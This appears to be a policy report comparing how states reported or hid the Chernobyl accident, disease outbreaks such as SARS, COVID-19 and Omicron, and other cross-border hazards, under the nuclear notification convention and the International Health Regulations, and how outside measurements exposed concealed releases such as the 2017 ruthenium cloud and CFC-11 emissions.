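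At 07:30 Swedish time on Monday, a detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant raised the alarm by accident when it reacted to contamination on an employee's shoes, according to Kyiv Post. Managers could not find the source and evacuated about 800 people from the site. The radiation institute learned of the contamination at around 10:00 and convened its emergency group half an hour later. A second research site soon reported abnormal radiation levels, and Finland and Denmark confirmed the same.

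Sweden's defence research institute already ran a network of air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests. The mix of radioactive elements on a filter from Stockholm showed that they came from a reactor accident, not a bomb. Each morning, meteorologists sent the institute calculations of where the air over its stations had come from, and that day's calculations pointed to Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13:00, five and a half hours after the first alarm, the researchers had ruled out every Swedish reactor and named Chernobyl as one of five possible sites.

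According to the IAEA's *Nuclear plant safety*, suspicion first fell on Ignalina, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. Swedish scientists also could not tell what had caused the accident or whether it was still getting worse. Forsmark continued preparing for a possible shutdown into the afternoon, which a phone call from Moscow would have made unnecessary. A timed log published by Laka, a Dutch nuclear archive, shows operators cutting power sales to Norway and putting an oil-fired plant on standby.

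Sweden's embassy told Soviet authorities that a serious nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of their country, and they denied it. The embassy tried again in the afternoon and got no confirmation, according to Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*. The denials made Persson, a Swede whose calculations had helped to locate the source, fear that he had caused a political crisis over nothing. RFE/RL adds that Soviet nuclear officials claimed to know of no incident.

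Some of them may have been telling the truth. At Monday's meeting Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, reminded the Politburo that only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

### Did Sweden force the admission?

The Politburo's working record suggests that the common explanation for Moscow's admission, that Sweden had detected the accident, is not quite right. The record gives no hour for the meeting, but it includes radiation readings from 09:00 that morning, and nobody in it mentions Sweden. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, and several others agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, argued that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Ryzhkov had already said that the cloud had reached Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, on Sunday.

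Dobrynin was wrong about the Americans. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya 2020) summarizes a CIA memo showing that the agency first learned of the accident on 28 April from Sweden, and then from the Soviet announcement. His remark still suggests that fear of discovery was a factor, as the theory predicts. But one remark in a long meeting is weak evidence of a motive, and Sweden's questions may well have affected how soon the Soviets issued the statement.

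Andrei Gromyko, a former foreign minister, had asked for the statement to be worded to avoid excessive anxiety or panic. TASS published a few sentences that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. They mentioned a damaged reactor and aid for the injured, but gave neither the date of the accident nor any radiation levels. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, reported from Moscow that nobody could independently assess the casualties and that Western diplomats feared a high death toll.

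The Soviet government kept its own citizens no better informed than foreigners. Gorbachev had told the meeting that the government should inform its own public first, but Kiev held its usual May Day parade three days later, while radiation there was elevated. A document in the National Security Archive's collection shows that the KGB used informers among foreign students in the city to find out who was spreading panicked rumours.

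Gorbachev finally spoke on 14 May. He said that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness, accused Western governments and media of exploiting the disaster, and proposed an international system for reporting nuclear accidents. The secret minutes from two days earlier record 345 people with symptoms of radiation sickness, a difference that could reflect revised diagnoses. They also record 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, a figure he did not disclose.

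### What the delay cost

The most urgent danger outside the plant was iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. The body stores iodine in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck, so a child's thyroid can receive a large dose. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so advice is much more valuable when it comes early.

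Suppose iodine-131 falls on a pasture once, and a child drinks the same amount of milk every day from cows grazing there. If only radioactive decay removed the iodine, stopping the milk after two days would prevent 84% of the child's total intake, stopping after ten days would prevent 42%, and stopping after sixteen days would prevent 25%. In practice, rain and new growth clear the iodine faster, but the burning reactor kept adding more for about ten days. The Soviet health ministry set its first limit for iodine-131 in milk on 6 May, ten days after the explosion.

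Sweden acted within days. Its radiation institute set a limit of 2,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) in a litre of milk, measured grass across the country, and had farmers keep cows indoors where fallout was too high. High readings in dairy milk were about 200 becquerels per litre, although one farm's sample reached 2,900. Poland's government, a Soviet ally that also got no early warning, began handing out protective iodine on 29 April and reached about 10 million children. Neither country's experience shows how well the same measures would have worked near Chernobyl, where there was far more fallout and much less time to act.

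The Soviet deputy prosecutor-general later told Yaroshinskaya that 160,000 children under seven had been living in the area most contaminated with iodine, and that 17% of them, about 27,000, received more than 100 rem to the thyroid. Such a dose raises the risk of cancer considerably, though Yaroshinskaya is wrong to write that it guarantees it.

The best estimate of the resulting thyroid cancers comes from the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). In a 2018 review, it counted just over 19,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in Ukraine, Belarus or the worst-affected parts of Russia. It attributed about a quarter of these cases to radiation, with a range of 7% to 50%. This suggests that radiation caused around 5,000 cancers, with a possible range of 1,300 to 9,600. Thyroid cancer is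 usually treatable, and most of these patients survived.

Delay did not cause all of these cancers. Some children inhaled iodine before anyone could have warned them, and some families in the countryside had little to drink except their own cow's milk. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many cases a prompt warning would have prevented. But milk was the main source of the dose for most of the children affected, and avoiding it required only knowing that it was dangerous.

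The Soviet government also lost its credibility by staying silent. In a memo written in the first days after the accident, now in the National Security Archive's collection, American analysts called the official figure of two deaths "preposterous". The figure was correct for the first day, but foreigners had no way to check it, and the government had just spent almost three days hiding a radioactive cloud from them.

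The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection admitted that the public was not always satisfied with what the authorities told it, despite what the institute called complete openness. Savranskaya attributes this to confusing units, advice that changed as new measurements came in, and a lack of trust in the early conclusions.

### The account given in Vienna

The Soviet government became much more forthcoming over the summer. On 9 May it told the visiting head of the IAEA that it was willing to provide information, and from 25 to 29 August its scientists briefed foreign experts at a meeting in Vienna. They brought a report that filled most of a 370-page American translation, and they answered questions in working groups. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* noticed that the report even acknowledged the reactor's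 tendency to surge when steam formed in the core.

It also left out the control rods. At the meeting, the Soviet delegation blamed the accident on what its report called "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by staff (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Weeks earlier, on 3 July, Shcherbina had told the Politburo (1986) that staff errors were the main cause but that the design also had serious flaws. According to Savranskaya, he called RBMK reactors potentially dangerous, counted 381 emergency shutdowns at them in five years, and wanted no more of them built. The leadership's public statement later that month focused on a badly prepared and poorly supervised experiment (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

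The foreign experts largely accepted the Vienna account. The IAEA's advisers later wrote that they had found it plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. They had only the data the Soviet side gave them, but they may also have had a reason to favor the explanation. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, notes that Western nuclear professionals were trying to reassure the public at home and endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Recipients are a poor check on a state's account when they have their own interest in accepting it.

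The data released in Vienna allowed Western analysts to find the omission. When they tried to reproduce the explosion from those figures, some could not get the power to rise as it had. They looked for another cause and proposed the control rods, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another conference in 1987. When a government releases detailed measurements, outsiders can use them to find what it left out, even if its summary misleads them.

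INSAG-7 revised the official explanation in 1992. It found that several of the operators' supposed violations had been allowed. For example, no rule had forbidden running the reactor at very low power, and the staff had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling system. INSAG-7 gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a weak regulator, but it still criticised the operators. It cautioned that nobody may ever know for certain what set off the final surge. It also said the original report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the features of the control rods in 1986.

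### Was it peculiarly Soviet?

The centralised state, the weapons-style secrecy and the officials who failed to act without orders certainly made matters worse, but communism does not explain everything that went wrong. Two accidents in the autumn of 1957, one in the Soviet Union and one in Britain, help to show which problems were specific to the Soviet system.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant in the Urals. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the plant's own town did not appear on maps. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 villagers, many of whom never learned why. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989, though its scientists had learned from it in private. According to an American cable that Savranskaya quotes, in 1992 Evgeny Velikhov, who had advised Gorbachev on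 Chernobyl, used experience from Kyshtym to estimate when the land around Chernobyl would be safe again.

Other governments helped to keep the secret. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the idea as rubbish. Documents the CIA released the following year showed that it had held reports of a nuclear accident in the area for years. The agency may have wanted to protect its sources. Critics suspected, without proof, that it also wanted to protect the American nuclear industry. The CIA had detected the accident independently, but it did not warn the public because it kept its findings secret.

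On 10 October 1957, less than two weeks after the explosion at Kyshtym, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found that a reactor making plutonium for bombs was on fire. The fire released iodine-131. On 12 October officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, and they soon extended the ban to about 200 square miles. Britain warned people about milk, the warning that mattered most to children, much faster than the Soviet Union did in 1986.

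The British government was less open about the causes of the October 1957 fire at Windscale. William Penney, a senior weapons scientist, finished an inquiry by the end of the month. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, refused to publish the full report because he feared it would damage negotiations with the United States over nuclear weapons. The government released a shorter paper that partly blamed errors of judgement by staff, and did not make Penney's report public until 1988. Soviet officials in Vienna were likewise willing to discuss the operators but reluctant to discuss the programme that employed them.

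After the accident in 1986, Germany and Italy restricted milk and vegetables because of the fallout, while France released little information and took no precautions. The French media went along with this for about two weeks. In *Learning from Chornobyl*, Liberatore attributes the difference partly to France's centralised government and powerful nuclear industry, both of which can exist in a democracy. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, finds that some of Chernobyl's core problems, including a lack of transparency in decision-making, also contributed to the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

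Other governments also wanted to hide bad news about prized programmes, but the Soviet Union was probably unusual in being able to hide almost everything from almost everyone for decades. In Britain, a reactor fire near dairy farms became news within a day or so, and the government could suppress only the explanation for it.

Chernobyl shows that a state can fail to warn others partly because its own officials have misinformed it, and that it can publish a detailed and mostly accurate report that omits a crucial fault. One case cannot show how often states behave this way, and the known cases are a biased sample. Chernobyl became public quickly because its fallout crossed a border and set off a detector. Fallout from the Kyshtym accident stayed largely inside the Soviet Union, and the government kept the accident secret for more than thirty years. Chernobyl's quick exposure also led governments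 to agree on a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, so what the Soviet Union did in 1986 is an imperfect guide to what a state would do under a duty to report.

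## Case histories: notification treaties in use

The convention that followed Chernobyl has required states to warn each other of nuclear accidents since October 1986. The International Health Regulations have required them to report most kinds of dangerous outbreak since June 2007. The WHO's member states adopt these regulations together, and every member that does not opt out is bound by them. Both systems rely mainly on self-reporting, but the health regulations also let the WHO act on information from other sources.

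### The nuclear convention

The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) covers an accident only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed a border, or could cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The Convention gives no figure for significance, so the state that had the accident first judges whether it must report.

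The treaty covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste plants, the transport of nuclear fuel, radioactive sources used in medicine and industry, and radioactive power supplies on spacecraft. It does not cover nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report other accidents but do not have to, although the five recognised nuclear powers announced in 1986 that they would voluntarily report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

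The condition about borders also excludes many accidents. The waste tank at Kyshtym would have been on the list of facilities, but little of its fallout left the country, so the Soviet government could have argued that it had no duty to report the accident even if the Convention had been in force.

If an accident qualifies, Article 2 requires two messages. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send details that help those countries protect people. Under Article 5, these details include the assumed cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather forecast, radiation measurements and how the release is likely to develop. The state has to send only what it has at the time, but must add to it as the emergency continues.

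The Convention requires governments to give notice "forthwith" and sets no deadline in hours. A fixed limit would be hard to choose because accidents develop at very different speeds, but "forthwith" makes a breach hard to prove. The duty also falls on governments, and nothing in the Convention requires a plant's managers to tell their own government the truth. On the first day of the Chernobyl accident, Moscow had reassuring reports from the plant, and a government in that position could have passed them on in good faith.

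The Convention gives other countries little help if the state stays silent. Article 6 obliges a state to answer an affected neighbour's questions only if it has already supplied information, so the article would not have helped Sweden's embassy when Soviet officials denied everything. The IAEA must pass on the notifications it receives, but it has no power under the Convention to investigate a country that has sent none. Article 11 lets a state take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but it also lets any state opt out, as the Soviet Union, the United States, China and France all did.

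Several of these gaps showed in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fuel, and no country reported a release. Scientists who pooled the measurements traced it to the southern Urals and thought the most likely source was Mayak, the plant where the Kyshtym tank had exploded. Russia denied that there had been an accident at Mayak. The levels in the rest of Europe were too low to threaten health, so even if Mayak was the source, it is doubtful that Russia had a duty to notify.

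### Do disasters produce treaties?

Governments adopted the Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. Boris Shcherbina, who had led the commission sent to Chernobyl, signed for the Soviet Union, which also agreed to apply the Convention provisionally until it was legally bound.

Some people who work on AI policy, usually citing Chernobyl, expect a serious AI accident to have a similar effect. But conditions in 1986 were unusually good. The IAEA already existed, and both Cold War blocs belonged to it. In 1985 it had published guidelines on reporting this kind of release, which gave the drafters a text to work from. Nobody doubted which country the fallout came from, and Gorbachev had himself proposed a reporting system in May. Promising to send a message also demanded little of governments, whereas they took until 1994 to agree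 on a convention about the safety of the reactors themselves.

Most other disasters have led to less international action, or to slower action. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to major reforms in the United States but to no treaty, since little radiation escaped and other governments saw both the problem and its solutions as American. Fukushima received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's members responded with an action plan, which Liberatore describes, that covered 12 areas of safety but was not binding. SARS led to new health regulations within about two years, but the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to no binding agreement. After COVID-19, governments took more than four years to amend the health regulations and more than five to adopt a separate pandemic agreement.

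A disaster seems to speed up an agreement that governments are nearly ready to make. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer fits this pattern. It came two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but the United Nations had been working toward an agreement for much longer, and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes. Governments can also reach agreements without a disaster, as they did in the treaties on Antarctica (1959) and outer space (1967).

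These are only a few well-known cases, and it is easy to find conditions that seem to explain a success in hindsight. Still, they are a reason to set reporting rules before an AI accident happens. AI has no international body with the IAEA's membership and technical staff, and the cause of an AI failure may be much harder to establish than the origin of a radioactive cloud.

### The health regulations

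When SARS appeared in 2002, the health regulations then in force required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no specific duty to tell the WHO about a new pneumonia. The 2005 revision closed this gap by adding a test that a dangerous event can meet whatever its cause.

The test is a flowchart in Annex 2, which appears with its latest changes in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Some diseases bypass most of it. A state must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or influenza of a new subtype. For anything else of potential international concern, officials answer four questions:

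- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the questions. If a city finds 20 people with severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, and three of them die, the event is serious and unusual, so the state must report it even if nobody knows whether the disease spreads between people. States usually hide outbreaks because they fear trade bans, but under the question about trade, the risk of a ban counts as a reason to report.

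A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment of an event. Annex 1 requires national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a country that meets this standard should notify the WHO within three days of the news reaching the capital. But the 48 hours is a requirement for what a health system must be able to do, not a deadline for each event. Local officials must report upwards "immediately", with no limit set in hours. India, the United States, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the notification rule, according to a compilation of proposals by WHO (2023). The adopted text does not include one.

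Articles 9 and 10 differ most from the nuclear convention. The WHO may use reports from any source, including journalists, doctors and other governments, so it can question a state that hides an outbreak. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must ask the state concerned to verify it, and the state has 24 hours to reply and hand over the information it has. A country that detects a dangerous disease in a traveller or a shipment from abroad should also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

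Article 11 gives the reporting state some protection in return. The WHO generally keeps a state's own report from other governments until the WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that the disease is unlikely to be contained. This makes early reporting less damaging for the state, but its neighbours learn of the disease later than they would like.

The amendments adopted in 2024 strengthened these provisions only slightly. If a state refuses the WHO's help and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should" now share what it knows with other governments; the earlier wording was "may". Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, an obvious reference to Wuhan. The WHO's Director-General can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above its previous highest alarm. A new committee of member states will encourage countries to follow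 the rules, but it cannot punish those that don't. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Canada, had rejected them, seven of them saying they first needed parliamentary approval.

### Four cases

The table compares three disease events and one nuclear accident. SARS came before the 2005 regulations, and the other three came after the relevant duty to notify was in force.

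| Event | First official knowledge | Notification | Outside discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | Guangdong health officials, by early January 2003 | China reported to the WHO on 11 February | Rumours reached the WHO on 10 February |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The Japanese government, within minutes of the plant losing power on 11 March | Japan told the IAEA the same day | The world knew of the earthquake at once |
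| COVID-19 in Wuhan | City health officials, in the last days of December 2019 | China replied to the WHO's questions on 3 January 2020 | Leaked notices circulated on 30 December, and the WHO found a public bulletin the next day |
| Omicron, 2021 | South African government scientists, around 23 November | South Africa told the WHO on 24 November | Botswana and Hong Kong found the same variant that week |

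China first reported on SARS in February, a day after the WHO received an alarming email about deaths in Guangdong. The report gave 305 cases and 5 deaths. Officials then concealed cases in Beijing until April, when Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon, told journalists about them. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. China had confirmed the outbreak with its first report, but it could still hide how far the disease had spread.

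Japan was much faster in 2011. Liberatore recounts that the prime minister declared a nuclear emergency and the authorities ordered an evacuation on the day of the accident, and credits the lessons of Chernobyl for the rapid release of information. That is plausible, but a government could hardly have hoped to hide an accident that followed one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded, especially since the IAEA's own seismic safety centre had alerted the agency's emergency staff that day.

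Japan's later disclosures were less impressive. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and in 2016 it admitted that its president during the accident had told staff not to use it. On 14 March the government gave the American military computer forecasts of where the fallout might travel, but it did not publish them until 23 March, after some residents had fled towards heavily contaminated areas. The nuclear convention would not have helped those residents, because it requires a state to warn other countries, not its own people.

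### Wuhan

COVID-19 is harder to classify. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. Someone leaked them, and within about a day ProMED, an email service where specialists share outbreak news, alerted its subscribers. On 31 December the commission published a bulletin about 27 cases on its website, where WHO staff found it. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January, roughly a day later than Article 10 allows.

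The WHO therefore learned of the outbreak after a short delay through outside sources, as Article 9 was designed to allow. Outsiders cannot establish when China finished its assessment, so they cannot tell whether it also broke the 24-hour rule for notification. A laboratory report that reached Wuhan doctors on 30 December mistook the virus for the closely related one that causes SARS, a disease that a state must always report. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had passed the result on to colleagues.

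China probably did more damage by withholding information over the next few weeks. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but nobody published a sequence until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released one ahead of the government. On 14 January the head of the national health commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to documents that the Associated Press later obtained. The government did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Other countries needed a steady supply of accurate facts after the first notification. Article 6 requires a state to keep supplying them, but the WHO cannot force it to.

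The dispute over this information has continued for years. The WHO's expert group on the origins of the virus reported in June 2025 that it still lacked much of what it needed to evaluate every hypothesis, according to WHO (2025). CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes the WHO's head as saying that China had not provided, despite repeated requests, hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that China's health commission rejected the report as the product of political manipulation and said it had shared its data. Nobody outside China can fully check that claim. The WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origins and, according to its head, had not been given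 access.

### What the recipients did

On 30 January 2020 the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alert at the time. Its advisers had split over the decision a week earlier. Outside China there were still fewer than 100 known cases, in 18 countries, and no deaths.

Many governments responded by closing their borders to travellers from China, although the WHO had advised against travel restrictions. The United States announced its ban the next day. Far fewer governments prepared for the virus to spread at home. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen.

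Governments responded to the alarm at very different speeds. South Korea approved a commercial test on 4 February and was soon testing thousands of people a day. In the United States, the national public health agency sent out test kits with a faulty component, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. Many European governments imposed serious restrictions only around 11 March, six weeks after the alarm. That day, the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, with more than 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries.

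Because of China's secrecy in January, other countries lost time when the outbreak was smallest, but that secrecy does not explain what they did in February. Some had reasons to doubt the 2020 alarm. In 2009 the WHO had declared a pandemic of swine flu that turned out milder than many people feared, and European politicians accused the WHO of exaggerating. The 2020 alarm also did not indicate how likely the worst outcomes were.

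### A report and its reward

South Africa did almost everything the regulations require. Its scientists noticed odd test results in November 2021, sequenced the virus, and reported a new variant to the WHO within about two days of confirming it. They announced it publicly on 25 November. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa, and the European Union and the United States announced restrictions the next day.

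South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report, so the variant had reached Europe before the bans began. Britain lifted its special restrictions after about three weeks, and the United States did so at the end of December. The regulations allow governments to go beyond the WHO's advice within limits, and the 2024 amendments did little to change this. The amendments gave the Director-General a role in helping the countries involved settle their differences, but offered no compensation to a state that loses money by reporting.

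Of the four cases, Omicron best supports self-reporting, because South Africa reported the variant even though travel bans were easy to foresee. It is an imperfect test of honesty, since Botswana and Hong Kong had also found the variant and South Africa could not have hidden it for long. But South Africa didn't deny it, as many governments have done with facts that were about to become public. Its scientists still publicly reported two more sub-variants in April 2022, after the bans.

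A legal duty probably also helps inside governments, where its effects are hard to measure. An official who wants to report bad news can tell superiors that the law requires it, and anyone who wants to block the report has to explain why the country should break the law. The nuclear convention and the health regulations also require states to name a contact point that is available at all hours, so the official knows whom to call.

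China's own record offers some evidence that a clear trigger for reporting matters. In 2013 it told the WHO within days of confirming human infections with H7N9, a new type of bird flu, whereas ten years earlier it had kept SARS quiet for weeks. The regulations had changed in the meantime, and states must always report a new influenza subtype, so there was little to argue about. Deciding whether to report the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan required judgement. But China had also invested heavily in disease control after SARS and changed its leaders, so the regulations may explain only part of the improvement.

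### What famous cases leave out

Like Chernobyl, these cases cannot show how often states hide dangerous events, because the table omits any event that stayed secret. It also omits prompt reports. Governments routinely notify the WHO of isolated flu infections and small outbreaks, but few people write histories of them.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that 100 dangerous events occur, and states promptly report 80 and hide 20. Outsiders expose half of the hidden ones. If historians write about every exposed concealment and one in twenty of the prompt reports, they will describe 10 concealments and 4 prompt reports. Readers will conclude that states hide 71% of events, when the true figure is 20%. Readers can also underestimate concealment. If states hide 60 of the 100 events and outsiders expose only one, the same historians will describe 1 concealment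 and 2 prompt reports, and readers will conclude that states hide 33% of events, when the true figure is 60%.

Individual cases still show what is possible. Omicron shows that states sometimes report bad news even when they expect to suffer for it, and Wuhan shows that a binding duty to report is not enough by itself to get the important facts out. To estimate how often states report, researchers need a list of events that does not depend on the states' own reports.

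## State reports compared with outside measurements

A few researchers have found evidence that the state concerned could not alter about dangerous events. Some used instruments in other countries, as Sweden did after the alarm at Forsmark in 1986. Others compared official dates with news reports, or official statistics with satellite images.

### Ruthenium over Europe

On Monday 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. The Ring is an informal network through which radiation laboratories in 22 countries now exchange measurements. Most European laboratories change their air filters on Mondays, and later that day the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported ruthenium too. The IAEA then asked its 43 European members for data and possible sources. All of them sent data, and none declared an accident.

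*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,100 measurements of the air and about 200 of fallout on the ground, from some 330 places, and rules out several explanations. A damaged reactor would have released many radioactive elements, but the filters held almost nothing unusual except ruthenium. Russian officials had suggested that a satellite with a radioactive battery might have burned up in the atmosphere. In that case mountain stations should have recorded more ruthenium than stations lower down, but they recorded less. Romania had the highest readings, but the cloud reached its eastern stations first and was about as wide as the country, so it had come from far away.

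That left a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel. The filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster than ruthenium-106, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls by half about every 44 days. Masson and colleagues used that ratio to calculate that the fuel had left a reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. Western plants wait at least four years before reprocessing fuel, because recently used fuel is so radioactive. The Mayak plant in the southern Urals was the only potential supplier of a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy, and making that source would have been a reason to reprocess fuel so early.

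The evidence for the region is stronger than the evidence for Mayak itself. A French campaign group sampled soil at eight places around the plant, none closer than 16 kilometres, and found unusual ruthenium at only one. Russian measurements near Mayak were among the highest on the ground, but people take more measurements near nuclear plants than elsewhere. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, later found that the ruthenium was consistent with civilian nuclear activity, which narrows the possible sources but does not identify the site.

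Russian institutions gave differing accounts. Regional authorities ruled out a release from their area on 9 October. On 21 November the national weather service announced that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, and Mayak immediately denied being the source. A Russian institute then invited foreign experts to join an inquiry, which concluded in April 2018 that it lacked the data to confirm any explanation. Outside measurements had traced the release to a particular region and dated it to within a few days in late September, but this evidence was not enough to compel anyone to disclose what had happened there.

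### Running the weather backwards

Researchers trace a cloud to its source with a computer model that uses wind records to follow the air back in time from the station that detected it. Masson and colleagues found that two of the paths calculated for the Romanian station with the highest reading passed very close to Mayak. If the ruthenium came from there, it must have escaped between the evening of 25 September and noon the next day.

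A single path shows only where the air had been. To estimate how much each place released, researchers calculate how strongly a given release there would raise the reading at each station. They then look for the releases that best explain all the readings together. In symbols, the reading at station *i* is

yᵢ = hᵢ₁x₁ + hᵢ₂x₂ + …

where each x is the unknown release from one region and each h is the effect of that region on the station, which comes from the wind model.

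Suppose two regions, A and B, release a gas. Each thousand tonnes from A raises the reading at station 1 by 4 units and at station 2 by 1. Each thousand tonnes from B raises the reading at station 1 by 1 unit and at station 2 by 2. If the stations read 9 and 4 units above normal, A must have released 2,000 tonnes and B 1,000. But if the wind had carried air from both regions to the two stations in the same proportions, no calculation could have separated A's releases from B's. Real studies use thousands of readings, and errors in the wind model cause errors in the estimates.

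Comparing state reports with atmospheric measurements exposed a breach of the Montreal Protocol. Countries had agreed that by 2010 they would stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas once used to make foam. Each country reports its own production, and since 2006 the reported total had been close to zero. But from about 2012, the amount in the atmosphere fell more slowly than it would have without new production.

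*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the difference to eastern China, using measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the team explain that the region's emissions were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than before, give or take about 3,000 tonnes, mainly because of Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of China, and large parts of the world have no suitable station, so some of the global increase remained unexplained.

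The measurements also could not show which industry was responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal factories. The government may not have known the scale of the problem, since illegal producers had good reason to hide from it too. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level. Independent detection worked here, but it took about seven years from the first extra emissions to the publication of their source. That delay is tolerable for ozone damage, which builds up over decades.

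Coverage depends heavily on where the instruments are. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* studied carbon tetrachloride, another chemical that damages ozone, using two sites in Zhejiang province that were more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from several eastern provinces. But a station inside a country needs that country's permission, which is a serious limitation when the state itself is under suspicion.

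### The test-ban network and the explosion at Nyonoksa

The largest monitoring network of this sort looks for secret nuclear tests. Governments designed it for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has still not come into force, but most of the 321 planned stations are working and send their data to a centre in Vienna. The centre passes the data and its own analysis to the states that signed the treaty, and leaves governments to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

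More than half of the stations measure vibrations in the ground. If a wave travels at 8 kilometres per second and reaches one station 100 seconds before another, its source is 800 kilometres closer to the first. The source therefore lies somewhere on a curve, and readings from more stations show where on it. Other stations detect sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air.

Vibrations alone may not show whether an explosion was nuclear, so 80 of the planned stations look for radioactive material. A typical station draws air through a filter for a day, waits a day for natural radioactivity to fade, and then measures what is left for up to another day. Half of these stations are also meant to detect xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test. The network picked up traces of the 2017 ruthenium as far away as Florida and Mongolia, but Masson and colleagues left most of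 the network's data out of their study because researchers can get it only under a confidentiality agreement.

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed at least five people at a Russian naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The defence ministry said a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded and radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then took the notice off its website. Two days after the explosion, Russia's nuclear agency acknowledged that its staff had been working on an "isotope power source". American officials later said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile. Russia has not confirmed this.

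Four stations in the test-ban network recorded the explosion as vibration or sound. The radioactivity stations nearest to it were in Russia. Those at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting two days after the explosion, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped three days later. The Russian operators blamed communication and network problems, while a deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. At least two of the stations later resumed transmitting and began to send the missing data.

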